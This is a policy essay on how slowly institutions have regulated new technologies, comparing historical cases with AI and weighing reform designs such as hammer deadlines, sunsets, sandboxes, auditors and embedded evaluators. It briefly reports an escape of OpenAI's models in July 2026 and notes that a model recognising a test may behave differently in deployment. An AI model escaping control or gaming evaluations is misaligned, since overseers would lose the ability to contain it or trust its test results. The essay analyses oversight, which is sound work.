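In three of the seven cases, a disaster quickly prompted the first response. Congress acted about ten weeks after the Moselle exploded, the Treasury four days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the SEC 35 days after the Flash Crash. But Congress's 1838 Act hardly worked, and the Treasury's guarantee stopped one run without making the next less likely.

Disasters also don't always produce laws. Langlois and colleagues compiled figures showing that 1830 was the deadliest year per mile on the western rivers, more than twice as deadly as 1838, yet Congress only paid for research. They quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought legislators responded less to the overall risk than to "the shock of individual disasters". Such shocks also lead people to misjudge trends. In the 1980s, Americans believed that flying was becoming more dangerous while it was becoming safer.

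The other four responses began without a disaster, but ChatGPT affected lawmakers much as a disaster would. It showed millions of people an ability that specialists had already seen in GPT-3.

First attempts at regulation usually had something important wrong with them. The steamboat law of 1838 was too weak, the Motor Carrier Act was far too strong, and the first recombinant DNA guidelines were probably stricter than most experiments needed. Even the single-stock pauses, the most successful of these first attempts, needed replacing within three years. The cases differ much more in how long the correction took. NIH and the exchanges could revise their own rules, while steamboat passengers waited 14 years for Congress to replace the 1838 Act and truckers waited 40 years for the commission to relax its rules.

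### What people knew and who objected

Missing information caused less of the delay than one might expect. Congress had the Franklin Institute's draft bill for 16 years before it passed a comparable law, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had written down the bank's main faults 16 months before it failed. Biologists and stock exchanges acted before they understood the danger. Officials did sometimes lack information. Nobody knew the size of the repo market, and officials needed almost five months to reconstruct half an hour of share trading. Sometimes they lacked information because they had not looked for it, as when the trucking commission had no figures on the effects of its own restrictions.

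People with money at stake resisted at least part of the reform in nearly every case. Recombinant DNA comes closest to an exception, since many scientists protested but no company had a product to defend. But industries were seldom united. According to Langlois and colleagues, shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose the 1852 steamboat bill, while western owners wanted a new inspection system. Owners also supported licences for engineers, possibly to shift some of the cost of training onto the government and the engineers. In return, in effect, they got rid of the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Trucking firms were also split in 1980. In both cases Congress passed the reform once part of the industry wanted it, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

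Six of the seven responses added rules on top of old ones. Layering is easier than starting again, but it keeps the old categories, so the EU still asks what a model is for. Conversion depends even more on which old laws are available. For example, *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) describes how American social media platforms at first took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law covered only copyright.

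### How much seven cases can show

Historians write about failures that killed people or cost billions, but seldom about institutions that adapted in time, so any collection of well-known cases will make institutions look slower than they are. The seven cases are also not independent observations, because six are American and the two AI cases concern many of the same models.

The dates also depend on judgement. An effective response to the trucking problem took 49 years if the problem began with the hearings of 1926, but 13 if it began when President Kennedy asked for less regulation in 1962. The run on Continental Illinois in 1984 could count as the first warning about large uninsured depositors, 24 years before the date in the table. The table starts the American AI case with an open letter asking developers to wait six months before going beyond GPT-4. But The New Atlantis' *How the State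 Built This AI Moment* points out that a White House council had published a report on preparing for AI in 2016.

Seven cases are too few to establish how common a pattern is. Disasters set off three of the seven responses, for example, but even if the cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 82 per cent. They were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The cases are more useful for disproving general claims, such as the claim that institutions always lag.

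### Did the state lag or lead?

Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue in a 2023 New Atlantis article that "lag" is the wrong description because governments helped create the technology they are now supposedly chasing. Canada, France and other countries have had plans to spread AI through their economies since about 2017. The US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes in May 2023. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to big technology companies. Doezema and Frahm object to what the scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative" because it focuses debate on catching up, and people stop asking whether they want the technology and what they want it for.

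The older cases support much of this. Public roads made trucking cheap. Regulation Q gave savers a reason to buy money market funds, and capital requirements gave banks a reason to sell their loans. NIH funded much of the research on recombinant DNA.

But a government can promote a technology and still be late to deal with its effects. The SEC's 2005 rules encouraged trading to spread across many venues, and five years later its officials still had no single record of orders across them. Funding can also shorten a lag. NIH could act quickly because it was paying for the experiments. The state's involvement matters for deciding who is responsible for a lag, but not for measuring how long it lasted.

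The article's account of the EU AI Act is harder to answer. Doezema and Frahm write that the original proposal systematically left out general-purpose AI, partly because big technology companies had worked to weaken the rules. If so, the gap was a decision, and "lag" is too kind a word for it. It is hard to tell how much lobbying, rather than a failure of foresight, explains the April 2021 text. But by that November national governments had put general-purpose AI into a draft, so they knew about the problem. The later argument over it was about interests as much as knowledge. The objection is right here, and "lag" should not suggest that nobody chose to wait.

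### The case for waiting

Some people defend waiting as a policy. Barack Obama said in 2016 that government should regulate AI lightly at first so that "a thousand flowers should bloom". The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless somebody can show that this would cause serious harm. The technology and business writer Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while law changes in small steps. He is wary of lawmakers who try to keep up, because their rules may suit the last technology and obstruct the next.

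Trucking is good evidence for holding back on regulation. Congress would have done better to leave truckers' prices and routes alone, and its mistake lasted for decades. Money market funds also paid small savers the market interest rates that banking rules denied them, long before the 2008 run on the funds exposed the danger.

The steamboat case partly supports them. Explosions per mile fell by about 70 per cent between 1825 and 1838, before any federal safety law. Langlois and colleagues credit small improvements by mechanics and boilermakers, helped by a standard engine design that let them improve one part at a time. They also suggest that safety improved because boats came to have fewer owners, who had more reason to supervise their engineers. That does not fit the early improvement, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 per cent in 1830 to nearly 32 per cent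 in 1840, before falling to 14 per cent by 1860.

However, waiting after 1838 meant more deaths. The yearly figures imply 151 explosions and about 1,560 deaths on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852. Langlois and colleagues' equation puts the death rate after the 1852 Act about 83 per cent below the level predicted from other factors, although it explains deaths much less well than explosions. Some of the equipment that helped in the 1850s did not exist in 1838, but if a similar act passed that year had prevented even half of the deaths between 1839 and 1852, it would have saved nearly 800 people.

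The delay does not seem to have protected invention either. The 1852 Act required steam gauges and sped up their adoption. Inventors received about 30 American patents for gauges between 1850 and 1860, compared with almost none before. Patents of every kind multiplied in that decade, so the Act accounts for only part of the increase.

Thierer and Downes therefore seem most persuasive about rules that control who may enter a business or what prices they may charge. Their argument is weakest where people already know what causes the harm and a test can detect it, as with boilers after 1836. Rules for frontier AI fall between these cases, because developers can test for some dangerous abilities but nobody has a test as simple as pumping cold water into a boiler.

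### Fourteen years and sixteen months

The argument for waiting also depends on how much changes in the meantime, which the calendar measures badly. People travelled 594 million miles on western steamboats in 1838, counting passengers and crew, and 2,036 million in 1852. The number of doublings between the weak law and the effective one was

$$\log_2\frac{2036}{594}\approx 1.8$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The EU postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, which at that pace is

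$$\frac{16}{9}\approx 1.8$$

doublings. By this count, 16 months in AI covers as much growth as 14 years did on the rivers.

Steamboat traffic, counted in person-miles, measures how much people used the boats, and so how many were near a boiler. Chip sales measure computing power, which is an input to AI and a poor guide to how people use it or how dangerous it is. The comparison can show that a short-sounding delay may span a lot of growth, but not that the danger more than tripled during the delay. Over the delay on the rivers, explosions rose only from 14 to 16 a year.

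The result also changes with the measure of AI's speed:

| Measure | Growth | Doublings in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times a year | 1.8 |
| The same, in 2023 | about 6 times a year | 3.4 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times a year | 2.3 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6 times | 2.9 |
| Length of software task that AI can complete | doubles every 7 months | 2.3 |

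The total comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the figure for agents comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Nagar and Eaves cite the estimate for software tasks. Growth on the measure used in the comparison has slowed a good deal since 2023, so AI is not speeding up in every respect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that nobody has a matching measure for institutions.

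### Does AI differ in kind?

Many of AI's differences from earlier technologies are differences of degree. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Steamboats and trucks also became cheaper and spread quickly, though less so than AI. AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which is a better candidate for a difference in kind.

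METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

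If AI progress in general had doubled in speed, the EU's 16 months would cover what used to take 32. With a 1.1-fold speedup, they would cover less than 18 months' worth, and with a 2.9-fold speedup about 46, which is a wide range for anyone planning a law.

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment,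 calls the estimate very uncertain. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether they compound is a question for economics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI methods, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves and $C$ the capability of the models. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first subscript when its second rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

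$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term describes how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. The second describes the new loop, in which better methods produce better models, which speed up research. In an invented example, the first term is 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement in methods raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total is 0.9 and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If the 0.8 becomes 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without them.

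Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if one more point on an index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent and rising. They published this estimate in September, before METR's assessment. The two findings are compatible, since progress can double in speed while still depending on more staff and chips. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could still weaken the loop. Models may also improve at AI research without improving as much at other work.

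On this evidence, AI is a very fast technology that has not yet been shown to accelerate by itself. If it began to do so, an institutional lag of constant length would cover more change each year, and the historical cases would be a poor guide to how long a lag is too long.

AI differs more clearly in who holds the evidence. Boilers exploded in public, and the government could print 10,000 copies of a report on the causes without making anything more dangerous. Anthropic invited METR to conduct an assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The secrecy has a real reason, but it leaves lawmakers dependent on what a company will let outsiders publish. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* that METR takes no payment for its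 assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Companies can be late in noticing too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

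## Proposals for institutions that adapt faster

Most proposals for keeping rules up to date with AI either ask lawmakers to decide something in advance, such as what happens if an agency misses a deadline, or give part of the work to people who can act sooner. Few try to make legislatures faster. Governments have tried most of the proposed designs on other technologies, with mixed results.

| Design | Stage of lag it mainly affects | Where people have tried it |
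|---|---|---|
| Deadlines with automatic defaults | Deciding | US rules on hazardous waste, food labels and mortgages |
| Expiry dates and compulsory reviews | Ageing | US states, the UK |
| Changes approved in advance | Ageing | AI medical devices in the US |
| Sandboxes | Noticing | British finance |
| Industry bodies, auditors and embedded evaluators | Noticing | US brokers, Indian factories, Anthropic and OpenAI |
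| A specialist agency | Deciding | US nuclear power |
| AI tools for officials | Noticing and deciding | US housing rules |

### Deadlines with a default

In November 1984 Congress banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste into landfills, ponds and deep wells, with a fixed start date for each group of wastes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write treatment standards, and companies could still bury waste that they had first treated to those standards. If the EPA missed the date for a group, the ban took effect anyway. Lawyers call such an automatic default a hammer provision.

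A hammer gives companies good reason to help the agency finish its rule on time. Suppose a factory would pay a million dollars a year to treat its waste under the rule, and five million if it had nowhere legal to put the waste. Each year of delay saves the factory a million dollars under an ordinary deadline, but costs it an extra four million under the hammer. This only works if the default is harsher than the rule the agency would write.

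The next table covers disposal on the surface. Its dates come from EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989), an EPA press release (1990) and EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

| Wastes | Default and its date | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | Ban, 8 November 1986 | Issued standards the day before |
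| Certain liquids and other wastes, such as those with cyanide, metals or PCBs | Ban, 8 July 1987 | Issued some standards that day and let the ban apply to the rest |
| First third of the other wastes | Partial restriction, 8 August 1988 | Issued standards for some that day |
| Second third | Partial restriction, 8 June 1989 | Put standards for some into effect that day |
| All remaining wastes | Ban, 8 May 1990 | Issued the last standards that day |
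| Wastes listed after 1984 | None, but standards due within six months | Missed the deadlines until an environmental group sued |

Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* reports that the EPA missed its 1988 and 1989 deadlines. That is partly right, since the EPA left some wastes without standards. But for those two dates Congress had set a milder default than the full ban, which came only in May 1990. A company could still use a landfill built to newer requirements if it certified that it had looked for a practical treatment.

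The last row is the best evidence that hammers work, because it involves the same agency and statute, with only the default missing. Dealing with the newer wastes took a lawsuit and four more sets of rules, issued between 1991 and 1998. But the 1984 law set the EPA at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos, 2023), and the rush to beat the bans probably took staff away from the deadlines that had no ban attached. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes a similar case study, in which the agency acted quickly but neglected other duties and left decisions to junior staff.

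The hammers did less to make the rules take effect quickly. The EPA could give companies up to two more years to comply if the country lacked the equipment to treat a waste, so the programme was not fully in force until May 1992, seven and a half years after the law passed.

Ordinary deadlines do much worse than hammers, which are consequences that take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline. Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that the EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required by a set date, and that deadlines speed up American rules by only about 100 days on average. Courts can order a late agency to act but cannot write the rule for it. Sylvester (2024) nevertheless prefers court orders to hammers. Wu would instead reward punctual agencies by having courts review their rules less strictly, and accepts that this would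 make some of those rules worse.

Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that defaults also protect rules from lawsuits. After the financial crisis, Congress wrote strict mortgage standards that would apply automatically unless a new consumer agency replaced them within eighteen months. Lenders sent the agency detailed evidence, it adjusted the standards, and nobody sued. The same statute required the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that shops pay on debit-card purchases but set no default. The Federal Reserve proposed a limit of 12 cents but settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage of each purchase. Shops sued and lost, then sued again in North Dakota, where a judge struck down the rule in 2025. That ruling is on appeal.

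Two rules are a small sample, and in 2010 mortgage lenders were in no position to fight. The debit-card case also supports Lipton less than it seems to, because shops brought those lawsuits to get a lower limit. If Congress had set a default of 10 cents, they would have had even more reason to overturn a rule that allowed 21 cents. A hammer therefore encourages lawsuits from people who prefer the default to the rule, even as it discourages them from people who dislike the default.

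Kornbluh wants Congress to use hammers for AI, with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules "as Congress did for hazardous waste". But Congress must write the default years before anyone may need it. A ban on dumping untreated solvents will still make sense in ten years, while a default based on training compute could be out of date in two. A 1990 law on food labels used a different default, which made the agency's own proposed rules final if it had not finished after 24 months. That would suit AI better because officials would write the default much later than Congress could. It would fail if an unwilling agency never proposed anything, so the statute would also need a simple fallback, such as a ban on releasing the most capable models without an outside test.

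### Laws that expire or come up for review

A statutory hammer helps to get a rule written, but the rule then starts to go out of date. A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* counts 35 American states that adopted general sunset laws, starting with Colorado in 1976. Few agencies closed, and by 2010 five states had repealed their laws, according to the Mercatus Center.

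Texas kept its system. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits it with saving $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on reviews. That is a good return for a small programme, but it amounts to less than $30 million a year in a state that spends well over $100 billion. The savings also don't show whether the rules had kept up with change.

The Cicero Institute's *New Research*, a summary of a study by one of the institute's own researchers, makes the much larger claim that sunset laws for agencies raised states' output per person by roughly 27 to 60 per cent over time. This is not believable, because hardly any policy has an effect of that size and closing a few boards certainly could not. The study's finding about design is more useful. The gains were clearest in Tennessee, where every new administrative rule expires within a year unless legislators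 renew it. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* explains the weaker results elsewhere by saying that the first reviews removed the most obvious waste and agencies then learned how to survive later ones.

Letting safety rules expire by default is dangerous, because anyone who can block a renewal vote can end the protection. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security standards for high-risk chemical plants, but the standards lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) defends temporary laws for some well-defined purposes but warns of their "political dark side". Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law.

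Britain uses a milder method. Many of its regulations require the responsible department to review them within five years, but they stay in force if it does not. In 2021 departments completed only 40 per cent of these reviews on time, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). Publishing the names of late departments helped at first. The backlog fell from more than 80 reviews to 47 during 2025, but it was still 47 in May 2026, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The science and technology department had promised to clear its backlog by April 2026 but still had four reviews outstanding.

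So an expiry date can remove a rule that people need, while required reviews often don't happen. A middle course would be to let the regulator's latest proposed revision take effect if the legislature neither adopts nor rejects it by a deadline. The EU already does something similar when the Commission changes the AI Act by delegated act.

### Approving changes in advance

American makers of AI medical devices used to need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually took months, for each significant change to their software. In December 2022 Congress let them submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again.

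Under the guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the planned changes, give a method for making and testing each one, and assess the risks. The plan for a program that finds fractures in X-rays might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. If a new version falls short, the company cannot release it. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

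The FDA accepted such a plan in February 2020, before the statute, for software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but only a small share had plans. There is little evidence yet on whether patients do better or worse when companies use these plans.

A plan can only cover changes that somebody foresaw. This matters little for a fracture detector, because the FDA reviews any other change. A general-purpose model has no single use to test against, and training may give it abilities its developer did not plan. A plan for such a model would have to be based on test results. For example, a regulator could let a developer update a model freely while its score on a hacking test stayed below an agreed level, and require a new review once the score went above it. This rule would depend heavily on the test, and a model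 that recognises a test may behave differently in use than it did on the test.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches and may relax some rules. This should help officials notice problems before the product spreads. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. The agency received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms tested their products.

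In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital in the two years after entering the scheme. The firms' chances of raising any capital also rose by about half. Firms entered at different times, so the economists could compare those already inside with similar firms that entered later. This makes it less likely that the regulator had just picked firms that would have done well anyway.

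But the study measured only funding, so it doesn't show whether sandboxes make customers safer. Investors may favor a firm because officials have examined it, or because they expect officials to treat it gently, which could leave its customers worse off. Researchers would have to compare complaints and losses to find out whether sandboxes protect people. They would also have to check whether the regulator updated its rules sooner because of what it saw in the sandbox, which would show whether sandboxes shorten a lag.

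The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens there, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. This seems reasonable for a hiring tool that screens a few hundred applicants. The damage from a frontier model is much harder to limit, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed.

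### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry set up a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

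An AI oversight body funded by its members' fees could hire people who understand the models and change its standards without waiting for Congress. FINRA is funded this way and employs roughly 4,000 people, whereas the government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it has legal backing. It enforces federal securities statutes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and oversees its work. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the commission could review the decision. An AI body without the backing of a statute or agency could not stop a developer from leaving it and continuing to operate. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight.

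The objection is sound, but it is a reason to pass a statute first, not to reject the body. Self-regulation can also be slow when members have to pay for something they do not want, as happened with the exchanges and the Consolidated Audit Trail.

### Licensed auditors

The government could also license private auditors and require AI companies to use them. Illinois and California have passed laws on outside auditors. According to Kornbluh, an expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom goes further and would have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously. Auditors who are always present could notice a dangerous ability long before they would in a yearly inspection.

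Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they examine chooses and pays them, as steamboat inspectors did under the law of 1838. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

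That is strong evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. The method may not work as well for AI. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get much the same answer, but experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Few people are qualified to run those tests, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

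### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also started to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff members had access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

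| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, they publish independently |
| What can it hold back? | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Having METR's staff inside Anthropic should help outsiders notice problems much sooner, since they can see problems in models that the public may not use for months. But METR's staff have less power than bank examiners, who have a legal right to see a bank's records and whose agency can order the bank to change. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Noticing problems is also not enough by itself. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors noticed problems at the bank, and it still failed.

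Redactions are harder to judge because outside readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company. The evaluators could publish the redacted version and give the full report to a government office bound to secrecy. Officials would have the evidence without competitors seeing it, though the office would need much better security and more staff than the present testing centre has.

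### A new agency and the bills in Congress

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency that would cover competition and personal data as well as safety tests. Kornbluh proposes one for AI safety and security. Such an agency could write new rules under a broad statute, so Congress would not have to pass a new law each time the technology changed.

Kornbluh lists several federal proposals from late 2026:

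| Sponsors | What they propose |
|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | A ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A working off switch for the largest developers' most powerful models |
| Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Reports of safety incidents |
| Beyer and Jacobs | Tests before release or broad internal use, by testers the government assigns, and liability for reasonably foreseeable injuries |
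| Senator Mark Kelly | Hazard levels for AI and safeguards for each, which federal agencies would publish within six months |
| Senator-elect Adam Hamilton | An agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

None of these was law by early December 2026. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hamilton does not take his seat until then. President Trump could veto any of these bills, and Kornbluh quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

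The proposal by Beyer and Jacobs fits the evidence from Gujarat best, because developers would not choose their own testers. Kelly's hazard levels resemble the containment levels in the guidelines for recombinant DNA, and agencies could raise or lower them as they learned more. But six months is very short, since American agencies usually take one to two years to write a rule, and Kornbluh mentions no default if they are late. They probably would be late, judging by their record with ordinary deadlines. The off switch does not depend on anyone predicting a particular danger, but someone would still need legal authority to order its use.

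Nuclear regulation is a discouraging precedent for fast approval. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not certify it until January 2023. By then NuScale had redesigned the reactor to produce about 50 percent more power and had just applied for approval of the new version. A delay like that would make approval of an AI model almost useless. Defenders of licensing can answer that reactors run for decades and that the law could set a deadline for reviewing a model, with a default outcome if the agency missed it. But that default would either release a model nobody had finished checking or hold back one that might be harmless.

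An agency also needs protection from people who want it to do nothing. Kornbluh suggests a separate source of funds, as Senator Elizabeth Warren insisted on for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This gives only partial protection, because Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half in 2025. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that a president could not stop enforcement just by ordering the agency not to act.

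### Regulators that use AI

Officials can use AI to keep up with AI, as the Financial Conduct Authority hopes to do in monitoring markets. AI could also shorten the deciding stage. The EPA once received more than 50,000 comments on one proposal about greenhouse gases. An official reading ten an hour would need about 5,000 hours to read them all, or two and a half years of full-time work. An AI system could sort them in a day and pick out the ones that raise new points.

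Letting AI judge what a law requires is riskier. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that Elon Musk's former cost-cutting team had built an AI tool to find federal rules the government could drop. The housing department had used it to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had made several errors and sometimes misread rules whose wording was correct.

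Carvão and colleagues find that policymakers already use commercial chatbots to interpret and score AI bills, and that the chatbots' assessments of a bill vary with the prompt and the model. Using a chatbot also creates a conflict of interest if the bill would regulate the company that makes it. Officials can reduce these problems by using several models, publishing their prompts and having a person check every conclusion against the bill's text, but the checking uses up some of the time saved.

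### What speed can cost

Agencies in a hurry often cut public consultation first. Congress can exempt a rule from public comment, and courts have let agencies skip it when a statute is complicated and the deadline very tight, according to the Congressional Research Service. A large AI company can answer a proposal in two weeks because it employs lawyers for the purpose, but a school or a small union probably cannot respond that quickly.

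Slow procedures do not guarantee a fair hearing either. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that when formal rule-making becomes too burdensome, agencies turn to guidance documents and informal pressure, which are harder for the public to see or challenge. The White House's private request to OpenAI in June was quicker than any rule would have been, but it gave outsiders no say. Publishing a draft and allowing a short comment period would have been slower but more legitimate.

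Short deadlines also make officials more dependent on the industry, because the companies already have the data. Lipton considers it a success that lenders' evidence changed the mortgage standards. It may have been, since the lenders warned that strict fee limits would make small loans harder to get. But an agency with eighteen months has little time to collect its own evidence. An AI agency with six months would have even less, and a handful of developers hold most of the relevant evidence.

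Quick decisions are often wrong, so it helps to make them temporary. On 19 September 2008, four days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Securities and Exchange Commission banned short selling of shares in about 800 financial companies, without notice or public comment. Those shares became more expensive to trade and many of them kept falling. By the end of the year the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, thought the ban had done more harm than good. By law such an emergency order could last no more than 30 days, and the ban ended on 8 October without anyone having to repeal it.
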